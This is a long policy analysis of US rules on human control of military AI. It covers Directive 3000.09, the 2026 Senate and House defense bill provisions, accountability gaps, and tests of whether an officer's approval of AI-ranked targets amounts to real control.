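# Accountability for human control of military AI, and the gap between written rules and practice

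## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and the attempt to make it law

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets the Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It covers weapons that choose and attack targets partly by themselves, and it mainly requires that commanders and operators can still exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive is an internal rule, not a law, but in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Department, voted to write much of it into the defense authorization act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. By then the armed forces were using artificial intelligence heavily, above all in the war with Iran, and several members of Congress doubted that an internal rule was enough to keep people in charge of it.

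In the Small Wars Journal article *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, also called codifying the directive insufficient, though necessary. Without accompanying accountability mechanisms, the new provision might keep up "the appearance of human control while the substance of it continues to erode". Tsotniashvili emailed this prediction to two reporters, and the article gives no evidence for it. The worry is still reasonable, because a person who approves every strike but is in no position to refuse one can satisfy the wording of a rule about human control.

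### From finding a target to striking it

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. Its last steps are short. A person or machine identifies a target, tracks it and attacks ("engages") it. Most of the work comes earlier. Commanders decide what kinds of target are worth attacking. Analysts search imagery and intercepted signals for places and people that fit, which is called target development. Planners choose a munition and how to deliver it ("weaponeering"). A commander approves the plan before a crew or operator releases a weapon.

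An autonomous weapon system carries out the last steps of this chain itself. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous in this sense. A more recent example is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that stays in the air until it finds something to hit). It can reportedly use onboard AI to pick out and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link.

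The directive also defines two categories of weapon with less autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as many guided missiles do. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator watches and can stop it. Journalists and academics make roughly the same distinctions by describing the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

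These categories depend on what a weapon's owners let it do as well as on what it can do. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The same aircraft could therefore move from one category to another if somebody changed a setting or a standing order, which is why the written rule matters so much here.

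Decision-support systems enter the chain earlier, proposing, ranking or describing targets or plans while a person formally decides. The best-known American example, Palantir's Maven Smart System, analyses intelligence data and evaluates possible targets. Small Wars Journal relays a New Yorker report that a user needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners used to work out how to hit a given target. In the war with Iran, he said, they were asking software which targets to attack, what to attack them with, and how to assemble the kill chains. A conventional planning staff has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part. AI may weigh the same factors, but Clark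 said it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

None of this software fires anything, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but it may have more influence over who dies than the weapon does. When American forces struck a girls' school in Iran early in the war, the dispute that followed was about reportedly outdated data behind the target, and the error could be explained without an autonomous weapon.

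### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in November 2012. The department amended it once, in May 2017, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a new version in January 2023. Observers with different views of the policy thought the new version changed little. Human Rights Watch (2023) found no radical change and called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. A more favourable article in Lawfare also found the substance much the same, but praised the update for making clearer which systems need extra bureaucratic scrutiny.

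The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) assigns duties to different people at different stages. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise the appropriate level of judgment. The armed services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get new input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must check each weapon against domestic and international law. Whoever authorises, directs or operates it must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force. Most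 new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The directive deliberately leaves the word "appropriate" undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper, which says the term is flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or every function within a weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds, while a headquarters planning a strike on a building may have days, and it would be foolish to demand the same deliberation from both. But somebody has to work out what a flexible standard requires in each particular case. Otherwise any level of judgment, including very little, can pass as appropriate.

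The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service points out, US policy does not prohibit developing or using them, contrary to a number of news reports. In the directive, human judgment over the use of force means that people decide how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. A person does not have to control the weapon by hand or confirm each target, so the directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

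The Department has itself encouraged confusion about what Directive 3000.09 requires. One of its officials told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This cannot be right as a description of the directive, which defines a class of weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action and explains how to get one approved. It may well be true of current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it also found no direct statement from the Department denying it. At best, the official described a practice that the Department could abandon without changing the directive.

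The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, the last exclusion covers software that recommends targets from a headquarters computer, which would exempt it from the directive's rules on weapon testing, interfaces and senior approval. Just Security considers it unclear where AI that plans and proposes courses of action would fall. Either way, the law of war and the Department's general ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, still apply to such software. But on the plain reading, the directive does not cover the AI most involved in American targeting in 2026, even though people usually cite it as proof of human control over that AI.

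### What a statute would change

A directive is an order within the executive branch. It binds the Department's staff because their superiors issued it, and those superiors can rewrite it. The Deputy Secretary may also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress's approval.

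The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting requirements that Congress has attached to Directive 3000.09. The authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 added a yearly report, due through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver. The committees should therefore learn fairly soon if the rule is weakened, but the public may not. No vote follows the notice, and the change stands unless Congress passes a law to undo it, which the president can veto.

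Once Congress has enacted a requirement, the Secretary cannot revise it and can waive it only as far as the statute allows. The burden then shifts to the administration, which needs votes in Congress to change the requirement. The defense authorization act is a natural place for such a requirement because Congress passes one every year and has used it before to restrict the executive. The Institute for Law & AI gives two examples. The act for 2019 in effect banned the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, including Huawei's, and the act for 2026 banned some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek.

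The objection to legislating is that the technology changes faster than Congress acts. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy written now could be out of date in six months. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, favours legislative oversight of AI in targeting but expects it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve. Michael Horowitz, the official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, said its drafters had deliberately made it adaptable, and he was not very worried about another revision. He still wanted Congress to establish in law "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

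These positions are more compatible than they look, because Congress can enact the principle and leave the engineering detail to a directive that the Department can update as often as it likes. The rapid pace of the technology is a good reason to keep test procedures out of the US Code, but a much weaker reason to oppose a legal duty to keep a responsible person in a position to decide, since that duty does not depend on how the software changes.

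### What accountability consists of

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It requires a person who answers, a body that asks, a standard for judging the answer, information about what happened, and a consequence if the answer is bad. Each part depends on the others. If no person is responsible, an investigator with perfect records can find a fault but cannot attribute it to anyone. A named commander whom nobody questions is responsible only on paper. Without a standard, there is no basis for judging the commander's answer, and without records, the investigator has to take the commander's word for what happened. If no consequence is possible, the body can question and judge the commander but cannot act on its judgment.

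In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The swarm would seem to count as semi-autonomous because the commander has selected a specific group of targets. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does search, and one of its attacks violates the law of war, it is unclear whether or how the law would hold the commander responsible, since the commander approved a strike on a formation that has since broken up.

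Suppose the brigade had every record a reformer might ask for, including a log that named the commander and drone recordings of every image and every decision. An investigating officer could then reconstruct the attack second by second but would still not know whether the commander had done wrong, because nobody had ever defined what the original approval covered.

The 2023 directive supplies some of the five parts better than others. It puts duties on the people who authorise, direct and operate weapons, so there are people who could answer for their use. It does not define the standard they must meet. It does better on information, because it requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. The officials who review a weapon before fielding can ask questions, but only about its design, because no one has used it yet. The directive's statement of policy attaches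 no penalty to a breach, so any consequence has to come from elsewhere, such as military justice or an officer's superiors.

Official statements tend to cover only who is responsible. The Department's statement to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command", which is much the same as how it would be assigned under the law of war. The statement doesn't specify who will question the operator after a bad strike, what records they will use, or what will happen as a result.

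### The course of 2026

Two events early in the year brought the Pentagon's obscure rule on autonomous weapons to public attention. In January the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department to adopt AI faster and become an "AI-first" fighting force. In February the Department fell out with Anthropic, partly over the use of its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that followed, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate a thousand attacks.

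On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that the update would raise the risk to civilians. The memorandum only partly supports that concern. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it does not order the removal of people from decisions to use force. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. However, it does not require human judgment over the use of force, and it promises "rigorous oversight" without naming an overseer.

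The memorandum's "Accountability" paragraph makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. These obligations do not cover attacks on foreign targets. Under a closing clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government or its staff.

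Five days later the Senate committee finished its draft of the authorization act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the standard of appropriate human judgment into law and add a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", with requirements for supervision, testing, records and the tracking of failures. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed the Department's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate.

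Press reports credited the human-control provision to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, but it had several sources. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text mostly follows a bill that the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Kelly's own bill, written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, supplied substantial portions. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left out that ban. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each made a separate proposal on autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee's text is less specific than these other Democratic proposals in its protections against domestic surveillance.

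The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach that bears directly on the gap in the directive. Its *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Department a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to also govern AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The policy would cover planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to attack. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change", and that seems right given how much of the kill chain the present directive misses. However, the House text leaves the substance of the rules to the Department. It calls for "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" but does not define accountability. The section on AI and the use of force also does not require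 the Department to name a responsible official, although a cybersecurity section in the same document requires a "single accountable official" for the security of the Department's networks.

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a July 2026 bill from Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, would require the Secretary of Defense to set up procedures that identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system. It would add to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons rather than replace it.

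The President had ordered the Department to issue a revised directive by 3 September, but it is not clear whether it had done so by December or what any revision changed. If Hegseth did sign one on time, the 2024 law required him to notify the defence committees by early October. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to put robust limits into the authorization act. Meanwhile, the Department continued its work on autonomous weapons. Hegseth had proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for it.

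The compromise between the House and Senate bills is the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomous defences against small drones, the level of autonomy for unmanned surface vessels, and the deputies of the Pentagon's operational test office, but no general rule on human judgment or responsibility. This is weak evidence that such rules were dropped, because neither chamber had put its rule in those titles. The House committee's was in its cyberspace title, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists the Senate's requirement of human oversight as section 1653, far into the bill. It is not established whether either provision survived in the later titles of the compromise. Until an enacted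 text shows otherwise, both remain proposals, and the only statutory duties known to attach to Directive 3000.09 are to notify Congress and report to it.

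## Why a statute alone may not be enough

Suppose Congress does enact the Senate committee's text. Tsotniashvili predicted that a law of this kind could keep up the appearance of human control while the substance eroded, but did not set out the steps that lead there. The prediction needs roughly four premises:

1. The law's key terms do not settle whether a person was really in control in a given case.
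2. Its definitions and exceptions leave out some of the uses that matter.
3. The Department of Defense, which the law binds, judges whether it has complied.
4. If the Department fails to comply, nobody outside it can set a consequence in motion.

A statute may not be enough when its wording is open and the agency that must obey it also has the last word on its meaning. Neither condition does much damage alone. Judges apply loose words like "reasonable" every day, and people accept this because someone other than the defendant decides what the word means. An agency can police itself fairly safely under a rule so exact that any outsider could spot a violation.

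The text to test is section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the authorization bill that the Armed Services Committee reported in June. Section 1647 draws mainly on Coons and Reed's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), and Kelly's, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). A shorter section, 1653, would require the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that keep the use of force under an identifiable human chain of command.

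### What the key terms decide

Directive 3000.09 uses the standard "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it. Section 1647 has a definition, which the committee copied from Coons and Reed's bill, but it sorts autonomous weapons by risk. A weapon belongs to Level 1 if its failure to act as designed would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and to Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The definition does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either level. The levels differ mainly in testing. A Level 2 system must go through the full list of tests, and a Level 1 system only through those relevant to its functions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares the Senate bills, is therefore generous in crediting section 1647 with "corresponding levels of required human judgment". The definition also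 applies only to the duty to sort weapons into categories, so the phrase remains undefined in the section's ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

An AI software tool reaches Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal or medical data, or if its failure would severely affect the Department's ability to perform the tool's mission. Danger to civilians is not among the criteria, although the stated purpose of the levels includes reducing civilian harm. Under a literal reading, a targeting program could be classed as Level 1 even if its failure would endanger a neighbourhood, provided the mission was unaffected.

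Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" more fully, as the ability of a commander or operator "to exercise informed human agency". Training and good design must enable the person to understand the weapon's operational context. The person must also be able to supervise, intervene in or stop its use of force, and to ensure that the law is obeyed. Just Security considers this the closest that any of the Senate proposals comes to defining meaningful human control. It improves on the directive because an investigator could check for specific things, such as whether the operator had a working stop control. Yet it defines responsibility as an ability, which a person can have without using. An officer with excellent training and a working stop control would still meet the definition after approving strike after strike without looking.

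Two qualifiers, both from Kelly's bill, loosen the standard further. The design requirements meant to secure it apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them, including supervision and the power to intervene, apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second qualifier is nearly circular, because Section 1647 is supposed to govern how engineers design a weapon. If they design one that loses radio contact after launch, nobody can supervise it, and the Department can argue that supervision is not appropriate given the design.

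Some such phrase is reasonable, because nobody can call back an artillery shell, and a rule that demanded supervision until impact would outlaw weapons that armies have used for generations. As a partial remedy, the committee also required a reviewer to verify, before development starts, that the design "can accommodate varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". Another clause requires operators to keep a means of disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way, with no allowance for system design. A weapon beyond radio contact would seem to satisfy one part of the section and breach another, so somebody has to decide which part prevails.

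The best objection to the first premise is that open wording suits such a varied range of weapons. The law of war itself relies on terms like "feasible" precautions, which military lawyers apply without numerical limits. A critic of Senator Slotkin's separate bill called it "problematic" to require appropriate judgment without defining "appropriate", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. If that complaint means that every standard needs a number, it would also rule out terms like "feasible".

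But drafters can be more specific without being rigid, and some senators were. According to Just Security, Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review, and Schiff's would require operators to assess outputs for compliance with US and international law. An officer can tell whether they have done these things, and so can a later investigator. Under Slotkin's bill, a weapon may receive a waiver only if its error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's. That rate can be measured, but it would provide little information about the person supervising the weapon. Congress does need some open wording, but the committee used more than necessary.

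### What the definitions and exceptions leave out

Coons and Reed's bill would exempt ten categories of system from its main policy, general duties and reviews. Two cover operator-supervised weapons that attack objects rather than people, either to intercept fast or massed attacks or to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The next seven largely repeat the directive's exclusions, though the bill exempts cyber tools only if they are reasonably judged non-lethal. Most of these exemptions are easy to justify. An unguided shell does not select targets, and a missile defence that waited for a person to confirm each incoming missile would sometimes fire too late.

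The tenth category is of a different kind. It would exempt any weapon that no person continuously monitors, on three conditions. The Secretary must have completed a review and found the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than the supervised alternatives. The Secretary must also have notified the congressional defence committees. And none of those committees may have objected within 30 days. (The wording of Just Security's summary suggests that the exempt weapons are the supervised ones. In the bill they are the unsupervised ones.)

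There is a serious argument for this exception, because requiring supervision would lead to more deaths if an unsupervised weapon really did kill fewer bystanders than a supervised one. But the Secretary would have compared the weapons using evidence that the Department itself had gathered. The committees would have had 30 days to challenge a technical finding, and silence would have counted as consent. Even an objection might not have been binding, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

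The committee's bill keeps the first nine categories word for word and drops the tenth, which makes it stricter than its model on this point. But the committee softened the rule to which the exception had applied. Coons and Reed required the Department's policy to provide "continuous and rigorous" human oversight, while the committee required "appropriate" oversight. Both versions include a separate duty to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons. Dropping the exception also removed the only provision that would have let a committee of Congress reject a particular weapon.

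In its place the committee exempted weapons that guide themselves over the last stretch to a target that an operator has individually designated, provided the weapon does not discriminate among potential targets. This is sensible, since a person has already chosen the target. But the committee also changed the definition of an autonomous weapon, using much looser wording. A weapon does not count as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a target *class* that an operator has designated, such as tanks or air-defence radars. An operator who launches a munition at a class has not decided which tank or radar it will hit, though the new exception requires a person to make that decision. Terminal guidance may mean only the end of the flight, in which case a drone that circles for hours looking for a radar would still be autonomous, but the bill does not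 define the term.

Section 1647 also covers less of the kill chain than its broad language suggests. Its requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting to help validate a target, decide to attack it, acquire it, or work out the timing and geometry of the attack. That seems to leave out much of target development. The section also doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons as such, though it would cover AI in them that supports one of those targeting steps. According to its official title, Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to cover semi-autonomous as well as autonomous systems.

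Finally, the committee added a clause on emergencies. Nobody may read the section as preventing the rapid development and deployment of AI-based military capabilities in a national security crisis, a military conflict or a war. The clause does not define a crisis or specify who declares one. It also describes the whole section as "temporary in nature", until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight, but it sets no date and does not specify who decides when the technology is mature enough. Coons and Reed had dealt with wartime urgency by letting an official waive one legal review, which at least leaves a decision that can be traced to a named person.

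The argument for these provisions is that testing and review take time, and an army that waits for a signature while its enemy fields new drones every month may lose people it could have protected. Responsible Statecraft quoted Slotkin, whose own bill includes a waiver, as asking for limits that were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial", a view shared by many in Congress. The emergency clause is only a rule of interpretation, so it does not cancel the duties in the rest of the section. A careful lawyer would read it as a warning against using the section to block a deployment altogether, but a less careful one could read it in the first week of a war as permission to skip the reviews. American forces' heaviest use of targeting AI in 2026 came during a war, so this clause would have mattered from the first day.

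### Who judges compliance

Nearly every duty in section 1647 falls on the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary's subordinates. The Secretary sorts systems into levels that affect how much testing they get. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering reviews a weapon before development and again before fielding, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee added the words "or a designee of the Secretary", which let the Secretary pick a different reviewer.

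The operational test office, which tests weapons independently of the offices that buy them, must ensure that systems work under realistic conditions. Kelly's bill would have barred the Department from fielding a weapon able to select and attack targets without human supervision until the office's director certified that the weapon allowed for ultimate human responsibility. The committee kept Kelly's standard but dropped the certification requirement, along with a duty to brief the defence committees twice a year, in secret, on trends and systemic risks among reported incidents. The only reporting that section 1647 still requires is an annual report "on the administration of this section", and it does not specify what the report must contain.

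Section 1653 requires AI-enabled weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", and the Department writes the successors. To the extent that the section relies on the directive, Congress would be ordering the Department to follow whatever its own current policy is. Section 1647 avoids this problem by copying much of the directive's substance into the US Code, where the Secretary cannot rewrite it.

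That protection against quiet revision is the statute's clearest advantage, and it would cover the pre-fielding review. Section 1647 would protect the procedure under which the Department may develop and field weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The text therefore does not support the stronger claim in Small Wars Journal that Kelly's amendment would "effectively override" the President's June order by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain.

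Letting the Department assess itself is also defensible. Every agency has to interpret the laws that bind it before anyone else does, and few people outside the Pentagon have both the clearance and the expertise to judge a targeting system. The Department's testers, lawyers and programme managers also have different bosses and different reasons to care about a bad result. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the draft's review requirements and incident repository as important steps toward better oversight, which they are compared with the present rules.

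Still, Congress can require more than a general report. The waiver notices it already requires under the 2026 act must describe the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Elsewhere, the committee's 2027 bill directs the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to review the Department's influenza vaccine requirements. The sections on autonomous weapons and human oversight contain no such order. A committee could still ask the audit office to review the subject, but the text doesn't require one to.

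### What follows a breach

Neither section names a penalty, gives injured people a legal claim, or lets outsiders start an inquiry. Operators may report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This protection is useful, but their reports go to the same organisation that fielded the weapon.

Bills of this kind sometimes include consequences. In a section on AI procurement, the committee provided for fines and the termination of contracts when companies break certain rules on government data. Another section would require large AI contractors to notify the Secretary of an acute national security incident within 72 hours, and the Secretary would then have seven days to notify Congress. A third would hold back 15 percent of the money for a data and AI programme until the official in charge briefs the armed services committees. The committee could have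 tied some of an autonomous weapon's funding to proof of compliance with section 1647 in the same way, but it did not.

The strongest reply is that the statute needs no penalties of its own because military law already supplies them. Commanders answer for unlawful attacks whatever tools they use. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, also makes it an offence to violate a lawful general regulation or neglect one's duties. If the Secretary issued the regulations that section 1653 calls for, and wrote them as binding orders to individuals, an officer who ignored them could face a court-martial.

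That reply is right about the law but mostly doesn't address the premise, which concerns who can start the process. Superiors and military prosecutors decide whether to investigate and charge. The strike on the school in Minab, early in the war with Iran, shows how much depends on them. According to Just Security, the latest reporting by July indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If the reporting is correct, identifiable people already had a duty to take precautions, but outsiders still had to wait for the Department to decide what to disclose. Section 1647 also places its duties on the Secretary, who must "ensure" that various things happen. If a Secretary fails to do so, it is hard to see who could be charged under Article 92.

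### Whether a weak rule can be worse than none

The argument so far is that a statute might achieve too little. Tsotniashvili's worry about appearances leads to a stronger claim, that the law could do harm by reassuring people. The best-known argument of this kind comes from outside the military. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as the risk scores that some American courts consult before trial. Green argued that the policies share two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies rely on that oversight anyway, they give faulty or controversial systems unearned legitimacy. Officials can point to the human in charge when critics object to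 the software, and vendors and agencies can escape blame when it fails.

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it.

The study is limited evidence about the military. It examined the texts of policies and drew on existing research into how people use algorithms. It did not measure whether agencies with an oversight rule went on to adopt more or worse algorithms than agencies without one, so its claim about legitimacy is an argument, not a measured effect. Also, a court system might decline to buy a risk score if nobody could promise human review, but a promise of review in a statute can hardly be what persuades the Pentagon to adopt targeting AI. It had already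 done so very quickly, under orders from the Secretary and the President, before Congress wrote any general rule on human control.

The reassurance may work on other people, though. The official who told NOTUS that a human operator had "always been in the loop" was already using Directive 3000.09 to calm critics, and was describing it wrongly. A statute containing the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" would calm them more effectively. In a single sentence, Section 1647 makes it the Department's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while providing appropriate human oversight. If that oversight proves weak, the policy of maximizing use still applies.

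Green's objection is also a reason to support Section 1653 more than any other part of the Senate text. The section would require training and exercises that assess the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, and that evaluate whether commanders can question, override or disengage a system's outputs. The results would be fairly close to the evidence Green wanted agencies to produce. However, the bill does not make fielding a system depend on those results or require anyone to publish them.

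### A ranked list and an officer's approval

In an invented but ordinary case, a program uses imagery, intercepted signals and old intelligence files to rank buildings by their likely military value, and puts eighty at the top of a list. An officer with authority to release weapons looks at each entry and approves it. Aircrews then drop guided bombs. One of the buildings turns out to be a clinic, which the program had ranked highly because of a file three years out of date.

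The better reading is that section 1647 applies, even though no autonomous weapon took part. The section covers AI that supports "the decision to engage a target", and a ranked list shown to the approving officer seems to do that. But the Department could classify the ranking as target development, which the section does not mention, and treat the officer's approval as a separate step. It could also point to the exception for systems "that are not weapon systems". That argument is weak because the exceptions list kinds of autonomous weapon, and reading them to exclude all software would cancel the clause that expressly includes targeting AI. The House committee's wording, which covers AI meant to "materially influence" decisions about force, would leave less room for dispute.

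If section 1647 does apply, the Department must review the program before fielding it, test it under realistic conditions, train the officer and, as far as practicable, keep records of the target data, the program's decision logic and what the officer did. It must also make sure that the program lets commanders exercise ultimate human responsibility. This last duty is poorly drafted, because the bill defines that term only "with respect to a weapon system", as the ability to stop the use of force "by the system", and the program uses no force. The officer could reject a building on the list, which a sensible reader would treat as equivalent, but the definition sets no requirement for what the officer must know or how much time they must have to do so.

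The section imposes none of these duties on the officer personally. The officer's own obligations come from the law of war, which requires feasible steps to verify that a target is military. Section 1653 would also require that the decision be attributable to a human commander or operator. After the strike, an investigator could probably attribute it easily, because the officer's name would be on the approval.

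Suppose the log shows that the officer spent eight seconds on the clinic. That is conceivable at the pace of the war with Iran. In a sworn declaration cited by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described a campaign of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, with Maven and a version of the chatbot Grok contributing. Across the whole force, that is a new target about every three minutes. Section 1647 sets no minimum time, so eight seconds would not in itself be a breach. A breach would more likely come from an earlier failure. The Department may never have trained the officer to question the rankings, or the screen may not have shown how old the file was, leaving the officer without the information the section requires.

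The people best placed to notice such a breach would be those who committed it and their superiors. The incident repository might help, since the Department would have to report cases in which AI selected targets inconsistent with the commander's intent, but the unit could honestly conclude that this was not such a case because the program worked as designed and the officer approved the target. Another category, "human-machine interaction failures", fits better if somebody recognises an eight-second approval as a failure. Members of Congress would see the case only if the Department chose to include it in an annual report or someone told them. The clinic's staff, or a group such as Airwars that tracks civilian harm, could establish what the building was and when the bomb hit it, but not how old the file was or how long the officer had looked at it.

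## When human control is real and when it is nominal

The officer who approved the strike on the clinic had the formal power to reject it, but may not have controlled it. Control is real when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and nominal when the person formally approves but could not realistically have decided otherwise. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The distinction can help hold people to account only if an inspector can apply it to a particular headquarters on a particular day.

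### What an approving officer needs

An officer can catch a mistake only if the screen shows the information needed to recognize it, including where the intelligence came from, how old it is and what stands next to the target. An inspector could test this in an exercise by adding a target with a known flaw to the queue and asking whether an attentive reviewer could find the flaw from what the system displays. For example, if the target's file predates the opening of a clinic there and the display omits the file's date, even a careful reviewer would have no reason to suspect the file is out of date.

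The software may filter out some options before an officer sees them, a problem that War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has removed the alternatives, the officer has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Adding explanations is not a reliable solution. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. The officer probably needs some evidence that does not come from the system making the recommendation.

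Time is the easiest condition to measure. An inspector can divide the reviewers' working minutes by the number of targets and compare the result with how long a proper check takes.

A competent officer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An officer who rejects every recommendation will catch every error but also reject the correct ones, so a test has to include both correct and flawed recommendations and count both wrong rejections and wrong approvals.

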